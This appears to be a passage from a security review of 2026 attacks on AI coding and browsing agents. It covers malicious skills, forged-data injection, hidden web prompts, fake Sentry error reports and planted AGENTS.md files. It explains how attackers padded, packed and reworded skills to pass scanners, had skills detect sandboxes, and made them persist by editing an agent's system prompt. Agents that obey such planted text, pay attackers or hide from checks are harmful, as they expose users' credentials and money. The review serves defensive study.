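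The researchers tried two scanners, and neither detected any of the original 12 skills. SkillScan looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and LLM Guard uses trained classifiers to recognise code, secrets and known kinds of injection. The same scanners caught between 62% and almost 100% of the skills from two earlier attack methods, which, unlike the 12, included code. The result shows that searching for suspicious code doesn't work on skills that contain none. It is weaker evidence about reviewers that read a skill and work out what an agent would do with it. ClawHub uses language models in this way, and Liu and colleagues recommend a similar check but didn't test one.

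### False data without orders

Model makers train their models to disregard orders that arrive in web pages and e-mails. An attacker can avoid that training by giving no orders. In agent data injection, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, introduced in July, the attacker falsifies the data on which the agent bases its decisions. One of their attacks on coding agents goes as follows:

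1. A developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in the online discussion of a bug.
2. The attacker has posted a comment in that discussion. Part of it imitates the format in which the agent's tool lists comments, so that it looks like a second comment under the maintainer's name.
3. The model reads the one comment as two and takes the second for the maintainer's.
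4. The agent proposes to install the package named there, which is malicious, and tells the developer that the maintainer suggested it.

In a data injection, the agent still does what the user asked. Choi and colleagues distinguish it from an ordinary injection by dividing the context into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. Trusted data includes whatever the tool itself supplies, such as the author's name on a comment. The attacker's text *A* always arrives inside *U*, but the model responds roughly as if *A* belonged to *I* in an ordinary injection and to *T* in a data injection.

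The attack worked in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and so did a variant. In the variant, the attacker proposed a change to a project and added to its description a forged record showing that the agent had already inspected the code. The agent then approved and merged malicious code it had never read. ElizaOS similarly accepted a forged conversation log as its own history.

Programmers prevent SQL injection partly by "escaping" the characters that separate one field from the next, so that the database treats them as ordinary text. Escaping doesn't protect a language model in the same way, because the model can recognize a format from characters that only resemble the usual ones. GPT-5.2 accepted forged records in 41.8% of tests when the quotation marks were escaped and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced them.

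The researchers compared the two kinds of injection directly by running an agent with GPT-5.2 through simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and data injections in 49.1% of 108. These results may somewhat overstate the difference, since the ordinary injections came from a public 2024 benchmark and model makers have had time to prepare for such attacks. Still, a filter trained to recognise injections flagged about a third of the ordinary ones and none of the false data. The only defence that stopped every data injection was a strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

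Choi and colleagues classify data injection as a form of indirect prompt injection, and most of their examples last for only one session. Data injection matters for context poisoning because it shows that an attacker can make an agent treat text as a trusted record without access to where those records are stored. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability reports. The makers of Nanobrowser, a browser agent that was also vulnerable, had not replied when the paper appeared.

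### Reading an attack success rate

All these tests start with the attacker's text already in the agent's context or about to be loaded. Liu and colleagues state that they assume the skill was installed successfully. A rate of 77.67% therefore doesn't mean that three in four people who come across a malicious skill will lose their keys. Forecasting that share would also require knowing how many people install the skill, how often the agent decides to use it, and how often a person or another program stops the harmful step.

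Approval is the hardest of these to estimate. Coding agents normally ask before they run a command, but Liu and colleagues ran their cases through an automated pipeline and Schmotz and colleagues used isolated containers, so probably nobody was present to refuse. Many developers also switch approvals off. In that mode, 10 of the 12 harnesses that Li, Cui and colleagues examined let the agent rewrite its own configuration, and only Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval. Approvals were on when Choi and colleagues attacked the coding agents, but the dialog included the agent's mistaken statement that the maintainer had recommended the package, which would have given even a careful reader a reason to agree.

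The tested models are also out of date. The newest in these papers are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their makers have released others since. Newer models are not necessarily safer. In Skill-Inject, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed contextual instructions in 67.6% of cases, compared with 37.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5.2 did much better than the slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex models, although those are specialised for coding.

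The new experiments use test cases written by researchers, and they measure attacks that criminals could adopt more than attacks criminals were already using. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub's public repositories. Of these, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did, and only 12 tried to change the agent's goals or override its instructions. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. In an earlier collection, described in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), 16 skills (10.2%) manipulated the agent's instructions. The two shares differ partly because the papers use different categories, but such skills were a small minority in both collections.

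Schmotz and colleagues placed each openly harmful instruction at five different points in the same skill and counted how many instructions succeeded at least once. Sonnet 4.5 had a single-run rate of 46.3%, so about 96% of instructions would have succeeded at least once if the five attempts were independent, but only 66.7% did. For Opus 4.5, the expected figure was 58% and the observed figure was 19.4%. The comparison is rough, because the single runs used a different set of instructions and another judge, and a new position in the file is not the same as a new session. But it suggests that attempts are far from independent, with some instructions working on a given model nearly every time and others almost never.

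An attacker can take advantage of this by trying different wordings before publishing anything. Liu and colleagues automated the process by taking 60 cases of attempted code execution that had failed in Claude Code and having a language model rewrite the skills over five rounds. With GLM-5, 31.67% of these cases succeeded after the first rewrite, 5.00% in the third round and 28.33% in the fifth. Small changes in wording raised and lowered the rate considerably, and an attacker needs to keep only the best version. A low success rate therefore shows only that the model resisted the particular texts in the test, and other wordings may still mislead it.

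## March to August 2026: campaigns that pass the registries' checks

After many malicious skills appeared in February, registries began to screen the skills they listed. ClawHub used VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal scan, Peter Steinberger called it "one layer" of defence and promised more, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The registry skills.sh, owned by the web-hosting company Vercel, added automatic audits by the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. The registry shows the results on each skill's page and hides skills that the audits flag as malicious, according to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*.

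From then on, an attacker needed a skill that would pass a check. Some attackers hid the harmful part where a scanner wouldn't read it. Others published a harmless skill and changed it after the check.

### Checked in one state, used in another

Security engineers call the second weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the textbook case, a program checks that a file is safe, and an attacker replaces the file just before the program opens it. With a skill, the gap between the check and the use can be much longer, because the registry checks the skill when its author publishes it and an agent may use it a month later.

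A scanner checks the contents of a skill's package at the time it runs. An agent that uses the skill later acts on the package's contents at that later time, and also on any outside content to which the skill sends it, such as a documentation page or a program to download. The scanner's verdict still holds then only if nobody has made the package harmful since the scan, the outside content is harmless, and the scanner read everything in the package that the agent will read.

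ClawHub rescans *P* daily, so its verdict is no more than about a day old, but it doesn't rescan *E*. An audit page from March covers a skill that downloads and runs a security scanner from Snyk (ClawHub, 2026). ClawScan rated the skill benign with medium confidence and advised users to verify the source of the outside program first. This is sensible advice, but verifying the source now doesn't tell a user what will be in the version that the agent downloads next month.

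### Five skills that ClawHub didn't block

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that anyone could still download. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Two of the five delivered infostealers. One account published both on May 17 as assistants for TradingView, a website for following financial markets. The skills used ClawHavoc's false prerequisite, again with an encoded command on a text-sharing page. The operator used a new server and a different infostealer, so a company that had blocked ClawHavoc's server was still exposed. Although the text followed the February pattern, ClawHub's audit passed one skill and displayed no verdict for the other.

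A skill called omnicogg, which offered to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify, exploited scanners' limits on file size. Its README began with a command that fetched Atomic Stealer from ClawHavoc's old server, and 22 MB of meaningless characters followed. Many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May. ClawScan's verdict is less certain, since Unit 42 writes that the review was still in progress but prints a screenshot that shows a pass.

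The remaining two skills stole no credentials. One of them, money-radar, advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time somebody used it, the agent first had to download a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website. Every product had an affiliate link, which identifies the referrer so that the seller can pay a commission, and the instructions in SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change every user's recommendations at any time by editing the list.

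The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted much the same result, but they depended on an assistant saving a note and later acting on it. The money-radar publisher's method was more dependable because the agent fetched the current list before answering any financial question. Many honest comparison websites also rely on commissions, but money-radar is deceptive because the recommendation comes from the user's own agent, and the user has no reason to suspect that somebody else chose the products.

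The last of the five, letssendit, recruited agents for a cryptocurrency scheme. According to Unit 42, it worked in four steps:

1. Each agent that had installed the skill sent some of its user's cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet.
2. When enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents.
3. The token then went on public sale, where buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
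4. The operator could sell its cheap tokens at the higher price, leaving the other buyers with the loss.

Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part or how much they paid in, so the skill is stronger evidence that the scheme existed than that it succeeded.

These two skills are the clearest cases of context poisoning among the five, because the agent itself carries out the harmful step, following the skill's standing instructions. The TradingView skills are as ambiguous as ClawHavoc, because either the user or the agent could run the command.

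Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it examined, so the failure rate of ClawHub's screening can't be estimated from these five. The screening still missed a well-known attack three months after the first reports. The miss had little to do with timing, because the link to the text-sharing page was in the package, where any scanner could read it.

### AIR's experiment with a changing page

AIR, a company that sells security for AI agents, tested whether a skill could turn harmful without any change to its files. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published the experiment on June 22, 2026. They said that preparing it had taken less than an hour. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the attack went:

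1. The researchers wrote a skill that interviews the user about a brand and then designs a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google.
2. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. The link led to a domain that AIR controlled. At first, visitors to it reached Google's genuine documentation.
3. The researchers offered the skill to a public collection of 156 skills on GitHub. The collection accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the collection's roughly 36,000 stars.
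4. They advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After many people had installed it, the researchers replaced the documentation page. The new page told the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's e-mail address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR reports that the scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those on skills.sh all rated the skill safe. The package they scanned contained nothing harmful.

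In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), Johannes Hoppe, who writes for the training company Agentic.Schule, checked this account against the traces the experiment had left on GitHub. He examined the proposal to add the skill, the review of that proposal and the skill itself, which was still publicly available in late September. He found no harmful line in SKILL.md. Its instructions were to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and a reviewer could notice that only by knowing where Google keeps Stitch's documentation.

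Together, these instructions gave an outside page the same authority as the skill. This is close to what Li, Cui and colleagues call context privilege escalation, except that the attacker didn't have to copy any text from the page into a more trusted file.

AIR says its script reported back from about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the agents by the e-mail addresses it received, which only AIR has. The Hacker News notes that nobody had independently confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR. The file and the proposal that Hoppe examined support AIR's description of the method, but they can't show how many agents later ran a script.

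An outside page can also turn harmful through no fault of the skill's author. Authors often put invented web addresses in their examples, and somebody else may later register them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills citing placeholder domains that now redirect some visitors to scams. A link in an example is less dangerous than one the agent must follow to finish its work. AIR later studied the second kind and found 925 public skills that drew instructions or software from dead links. It registered the abandoned addresses and claims that this gave it control of about 134,000 agents. These figures come from AIR alone and appear in *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

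### The Paperclip campaign, day by day

In July 2026, a criminal did what AIR had done in June, but to commit real theft. The criminal targeted users of Paperclip, a tool for coordinating AI agents' work, and of Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from the public records of GitHub, skills.sh and PyPI, the main registry for Python software.

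| Date (2026) | Skills and copied source code | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | The operator registers a domain one letter away from Paperclip's name and copies the whole project to a look-alike GitHub account | |
| July 5 | The copied skills, still clean, first show installs on skills.sh | |
| July 6 | The operator adds code to the copied Paperclip server that downloads and runs malware | |
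| July 11 | The operator adds a poisoned setup document in seven places; the skills reach eighth place on the trending list | |
| July 13 | | A fake Browser Use package appears on PyPI, and researchers identify it in under two hours |
| July 20 | | A fake Paperclip package appears, and a researcher identifies it within the hour |
| July 26 | | PyPI records the last downloads of both packages |
| July 30 | The operator adds a script that starts the malware whenever somebody installs the copied Paperclip | |
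| August 1–2 | Zenity notices the skills late on August 1; Vercel and GitHub remove them on August 2 | |

The skills that appeared on skills.sh on July 5 were exact copies of Paperclip's own, so a scan that day would have correctly found them clean. By the time the operator poisoned them on July 11, they had installs and a place among the popular skills, which the poisoned versions kept because their names stayed the same. People who had installed the skills before July 11 presumably kept clean copies until they updated.

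Even after July 11, the main file of each skill described only legitimate work. The harmful step was in a separate setup document, which the agent was told to open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. The skill format recommends this kind of staged loading. The skills for planning and for managing agents sent the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred to the setup document. A person or program reviewing the SKILL.md of one of these skills would have had to follow two references to reach the command.

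The setup document told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it, delete it, and then install the attacker's copy of Paperclip. The download command turned off the check of the server's identity. The document also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned the agent against the genuine package. This gave an agent that had learned the correct procedure in training a reason to disregard that procedure.

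This part of the campaign is context poisoning under any broad definition, since the text was addressed to an agent and meant to make it run the command. The rest was conventional and did not require a model to follow instructions. The malware could also start from the altered server code, from the July 30 installation script, or when somebody used one of the Python packages.

### What the malware looked for

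The program that Zenity recovered was only about 10,000 bytes and consisted mostly of a list of locations to search. The operator had configured it to check 127 locations on macOS and other Unix-like systems (71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project) and 108 on Windows. A typical victim would have had files in only some of them. The program bundled the contents of any files it found with details about the machine and sent everything to the attacker's server.

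The list covers server login keys, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, tokens for publishing software packages, database passwords and the settings of deployment services. It also includes many variants of the .env file, which ClawHavoc's infostealer did not take, but no browser password stores or cryptocurrency wallets. This operator seems to have written the program for developers' machines, where a thief can use one stolen publishing token to poison another package.

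Zenity Labs ran the skills in a sandbox and observed the server delivering this program, so the attack worked at least some of the time. But its dated sightings of the server run only from July 16 to July 21, so it is uncertain whether an agent that followed the setup document before or after those dates would have received working malware.

### Two hours on PyPI, three weeks on skills.sh

The operator distributed variants of the same malware through two registries in the same month, and the variants sent stolen data to the same server. Researchers identified the two Python packages within about two hours, but the poisoned skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Because the attacks were so similar, the difference in detection time is more informative than it would be for unrelated attacks.

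PyPI has years of experience with malicious uploads, and outside parties routinely inspect new packages there. Kamil Mańkowski, an independent researcher, reported both packages, and Amazon's automatic inspection service also reported the first. Both contained code that searched for credentials, which such inspections are designed to find. The skills contained a few lines of installation advice in a secondary document, added six days after the listing appeared. The three scanners evidently didn't flag the skills as malicious, or skills.sh would have hidden them.

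These times somewhat overstate the contrast because they measure how long it took somebody to identify a package, not how long it could do harm. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until July 26, almost two weeks after the report on the first.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours after Zenity reported them, but Zenity warns that copies may remain on users' machines and in other projects. Registries also copy from GitHub and from one another. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that public AI registries contained more than 600 listings for malicious repositories in FakeGit, another 2026 infostealer campaign.

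### What 1.7 million installs means

By August 2, the Paperclip skills showed more than 1.7 million installs. This total is the sum of several counters, which record installations regardless of who makes them or how often. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts the total next to the word "victims", but the article explains that Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

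The counters also seem to have risen together. On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, almost six times as many. Later, individual skills showed close to 300,000 each, again about a sixth of the total. This would happen if most people installed the whole collection at once, adding one to every counter. In that case, 1.7 million skill installs would correspond to fewer than 300,000 installations of the collection.

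Even that would be a poor estimate of the number of victims. An automated build system may reinstall the same skills many times a day. One of the skills already had 2,264 installs on July 5, which seems high for a three-day-old copy of somebody else's project, so automated installs may have inflated the counters from the start. The setup document also did no harm until an agent opened it and ran the command, and if Paperclip was already running, the agent had no reason to do so. The number of people who lost credentials could be far below 300,000, and the published evidence doesn't establish a minimum.

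Zenity (2026) announced the research at the Black Hat security conference on August 6, along with a free service for testing skills. It reported dozens of malicious skills. More than 30% of the skills it classed as dangerous used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run malware, but the announcement doesn't give the exact number of dangerous skills. One skill had more than 250,000 installs. It went undetected for several months and entered the top 150 of a popular registry during that time.

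Two other skills in the announcement were written to stay installed. One had the agent add a line to its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. The other replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating new skills without telling the user. In both cases, deleting the malicious skill's file would not have fully restored the agent. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the free service also promotes Zenity's business. The dates and removals in the Paperclip case are easier to check, because much of that history was public.

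### Why scanners miss malicious skills

Static scanners, such as those on ClawHub, examine a skill's files without running them. They are fast, use little computing power, and work on malware that nobody has tried to hide.

Scanning works much less well against an attacker who can test a skill on the scanner before publishing it. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in June 2026, describes how the company's researchers got malicious skills past Cisco's open-source scanner, ClawHub's two checks and the three audits on skills.sh. Three of their four skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build.

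To pass ClawHub's checks, the researchers put 100,000 blank lines before the malicious code, a simpler version of omnicogg's padding. ClawScan cut the file off before it reached the code, and the blank lines seemed to interfere with the analysis by VirusTotal's language model. Another skill kept its real instructions inside a word-processor document. A third contained a harmless script and a compiled version, the form a computer runs, that did something else. The scanners either skipped the compiled file or couldn't interpret it.

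The fourth skill openly redirected the developer's package manager, the program that downloads software libraries, to a server under an attacker's control. Comments in the script falsely described it as the company's own approved server. Cisco's scanner, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the address but rated it a minor concern. Its warning covered the risk that an outsider might one day take over the server, but not the possibility that the server was hostile from the start. The researchers arrived at the wording after a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because the scanner stayed the same while they revised the skill.

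A stricter scanner would also reject legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for Office documents contain a script that changes how another program loads its components, to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Malware uses the same technique. Cisco's scanner correctly accepted the explanation in the script's comments. But a scanner can't tell from the text whether an explanation is true, so one that accepts Anthropic's comments has little basis for rejecting an attacker's.

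Scanners also skip whole categories of files to save time. VentureBeat reports that scanners from Snyk, Cisco and VirusTotal don't inspect test files bundled with a skill, although a developer's usual testing tools will run those files with full access to the machine. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that in November, one infected skill from the TrojanPony campaign was still on a public list and had passed three automated checks. The campaign's malware was a Windows program inside the package, where a scanner could have examined it.

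### Running the skill instead of reading it

The alternative is to let an agent use the skill in a sandbox and record what happens. Zenity's service does this and plants false credentials as bait. If the skill makes the agent collect the credentials and send them out, the record shows the attack, even when the skill's instructions are worded to look harmless.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Cloak and Detonate*. They first disguised 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub in two ways and submitted them to eight scanners. Rewriting altered or rearranged the suspicious parts without changing their effect. Packing moved the harmful content to a place that the scanner doesn't read, from which the agent later restores it. For each scanner, more than 90% of the skills it had originally flagged passed after packing. Rewriting succeeded more than 80% of the time with most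 of the scanners that search for patterns. The disguises didn't stop skills from working, since two agents used disguised versions of ordinary skills about as well as the originals.

The researchers then built a sandbox called SkillDetonate. When the agent opens a sensitive file, the sandbox replaces the secret with a marker and tracks it through other files, programs and the agent's own writing. It flags the skill if marked data goes to an address that isn't on a trusted list. It also flags skills that write outside their permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

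The researchers tested the detection method on malicious skills from MalSkillBench and harmless skills from another benchmark. They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with an agent that only read each skill and judged whether it was malicious.

| Detector | Malicious skills found, undisguised | Found after rewriting | Found after packing | Harmless skills flagged, on average | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
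| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
| Agent that reads the skill | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did better than the sandbox on undisguised skills. Its performance collapsed once the skills were rewritten, partly because Ji and colleagues had tuned the disguise against this scanner. An attacker could do the same, since the scanner is open source.

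The sandbox figures also somewhat overstate detection, because the researchers tested only the 622 of the collection's 703 malicious skills whose harmful effect they could reproduce on a single Linux machine. If the other 81 count as misses, the average detection rate falls from 87.3% to about 77%. Two accounts published most of the collection, so all these percentages depend heavily on how well each method handles a few repeated designs.

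Tracking the marked data mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate found nearly as many attacks on a separate benchmark but flagged 16% of the harmless skills instead of 2%, because harmless skills also read credentials and connect to the internet. The sandbox also has to carry out any new instructions that a skill creates while it runs. When the researchers switched that function off, the detection rate for packed skills in the same benchmark fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

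In most of the attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent in the sandbox read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. A skill can therefore pass the test because the sandbox's model refused the attack, and still harm a user whose agent runs on a more obedient model. In other cases, the skill needed a server that had since gone offline, or an account or key that the sandbox didn't have. An attacker can also write a skill that tells the agent to look for signs of a sandbox and behave well if it finds any. Ji and colleagues suggest running each skill several times with different requests and building an agent that follows every instruction it meets, but they didn't test either idea.

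A sandbox would have caught some of these months' campaigns more easily than others. An agent that read the start of omnicogg's file would have seen the command despite the padding. A sandbox would have exposed the poisoned setup document in the Paperclip skills only if the agent had to install Paperclip. The money-radar skill stole no files, so catching it would have required somebody to decide first that undisclosed affiliate links count as harm. An agent without a cryptocurrency wallet would have had nothing to send to the operator of letssendit.

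AIR's skill would have passed in a sandbox too, as long as its link still led to Google's documentation. A registry can only catch a later change by running the skill repeatedly. At 153 seconds each, running 100,000 skills once a day would occupy about 177 sandboxes around the clock, compared with about 24 for a scanner that takes 21 seconds. A large registry could run that many, but an attacker who controls the outside page can also choose which visitors see the harmful version. The scam sites behind the placeholder domains already hid their redirects from some visitors, and Manifold Security saw the redirects on macOS. A sandbox that runs Linux, as SkillDetonate does, might have received a harmless page every time.

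## June to December 2026: instructions planted where agents work

The campaigns that spread through skills needed somebody to install one. An attacker can avoid that step by putting instructions where an agent already goes for its work, such as a search result, an error log, a repository or the browser's downloads folder. From June 2026 on, security companies reported several attacks of this kind. Some were live attacks by criminals, and others were demonstrations by the companies' own researchers.

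### Web pages with text for agents only

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns that relied on search engines to bring agents to hostile websites. In the first, the attacker built a documentation site for a fake Python library and filled its code with keywords about installation errors, so it would rank high when a developer or an agent searched for help. Outside the page's visible area, the attacker placed text that agents would still read, which presented a $3 payment for a developer key as the routine way to clear an error. The attacker repeated the offer in the page's structured metadata, a machine-readable summary for search engines, which some agents may give more weight than ordinary text. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, and the page then displayed an invented key.

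Zscaler, a security company, linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories that led to similar websites. Their names advertise tools for tasks such as restaurant bookings and visa applications. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, because a few dollars won't trigger a fraud alert or exceed a user's spending limit for an agent.

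Zscaler's researchers then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had also been among the models that complied most often in the Skill-Inject tests. The test shows only which models would pay under these conditions, though Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact".

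It is unclear whether the scam earned anything. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. The payments are therefore not evidence that an agent paid, though an agent could have paid by card, which the wallet would not show. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a human developer, because the visible part of the page asked developers for the same fee. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns, but Zscaler documents none.

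The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a look-alike address. Hidden text directed language models to rank the copy as the official site. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites they would trust for DeBank. No model accepted the copy when the researchers also supplied the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when given other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing to compare it with.

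Both campaigns are indirect prompt injection, because the text leaves the context when the session ends. They would become context poisoning if an agent stored the false conclusion. Zscaler warns that in the DeBank case, an assistant that saved the copy's address as the official one could give it to the user weeks later.

### False error reports

A hostile web page can affect an agent only if the agent finds it. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, demonstrated a way to send text directly to a company's coding agent. The attack, which Tenet calls agentjacking, uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications.

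Many websites contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors to Sentry. The key can't read any data, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an attacker can copy the key and submit an invented error, with text that imitates the format of Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later tells the agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, treats the invented advice as Sentry's, and runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. The forged comments that Choi and colleagues used worked in much the same way, because the model judged a text's source by its format.

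Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would let an attacker submit an invented error. The attack could work only against those that also have an agent reading their Sentry errors.

Accounts of the test differ. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents that acted on the errors "in controlled testing", and confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports more than 100 companies instead. Either way, the attack worked on some machines outside Tenet's laboratory. Tenet informed Sentry on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter.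 A filter can block known wording, but attackers can reword their text to avoid it.

Another group of researchers ran a field test with llms.txt, a file in which a website describes its contents for language models. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, they collected 8,265 such files and found 120, each on a different site, that pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published packages that did nothing but report back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The reports also showed which programs had started the installations, including Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes. The agents had followed outdated or mistaken references that the websites' owners had published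 with no intent to deceive. Users of AIR's 925 skills with dead links could have done the same.

### A repository that fetches its attack

On June 25, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI products, published a demonstration of an attack that uses a clean-looking repository. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) downloaded the repository and asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the project's requirements and tried to start it, but the program stopped with an error message that named a setup command. Claude Code ran the command to fix the error. The setup script then fetched text from a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory, and ran it as a command, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

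The setup script contains the line that runs whatever is in the DNS record, and a scanner or a careful reviewer could flag that line even though the final command is outside the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would catch the attack. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the attacker's command. The agent makes the attack easier mainly because it treats the error as a problem to solve and runs the setup command without checking why a deployment tool needs it.

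The attacker can also change the command at any time by editing the DNS record, just as AIR could change its documentation page. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a successful attack but give no success rate.

### Git settings that run before the model does

The Sentry and 0DIN attacks depended on a model deciding to act on text it had read. Manifold Security demonstrated a way for a repository to run commands through coding agents without any such decision. The findings, published in September as GitSpawn, cover eight flaws in seven command-line agents, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

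Git, the program that records a project's history, can speed up its search for changed files by running a helper command specified in a settings file inside the project. When a coding agent starts, its harness runs Git in the background to see which files have changed, and Git runs the helper. An attacker who controls the settings file can choose a command that runs outside the agent's sandbox, without an approval request. In Claude Code and Hermes, the command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In the agent goose, one of the vulnerable functions ran the command before goose contacted a model.

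Like the approval flaws of 2025, this is a software flaw, because nobody has to persuade the model of anything and a harness that ignores the setting removes the problem. Four of the eight flaws had no fix at publication, including a second one in Claude Code. The same day, OpenAI published three entries on flaws of the same type in Codex. In November 2025, Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from running Git before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

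The attack doesn't work when a developer copies a repository with Git's usual clone command, because Git doesn't copy that settings file. The project has to arrive as a complete folder, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a Cursor flaw, which Manifold reported in July, that let even a cloned repository run commands before the trust prompt.

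Criminals already use fake job interviews to get developers to open unfamiliar projects. Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) cites Contagious Interview, a live campaign, as an example. A candidate who receives a take-home exercise has good reason to open it and to trust the folder so that the agent can work. Google Cloud describes a live sample of this kind, a project file in a supposed coding challenge, set up to download and run hidden code when somebody opened the project. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. As with GitSpawn, the editor could run the code without involving a model.

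### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, a live case came to light in which the attacker did rely on a model. Forever Security, which monitors AI agents on its customers' machines, received an alert when a customer's coding agent tried to install an npm package called function-color. Forever's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the package was known malware, but the agent's reason for installing it was new. Researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the installation to an instruction in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the instruction in a section near the end. Nobody at the customer had put the file there or knew where it had come from.

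A website can put a file in a user's Downloads folder without the user's help, and it can choose the file's name and contents. This has been fairly safe for years because operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet. Those protections don't apply to text files, but a coding agent started in the Downloads folder loads any AGENTS.md it finds there as standing instructions.

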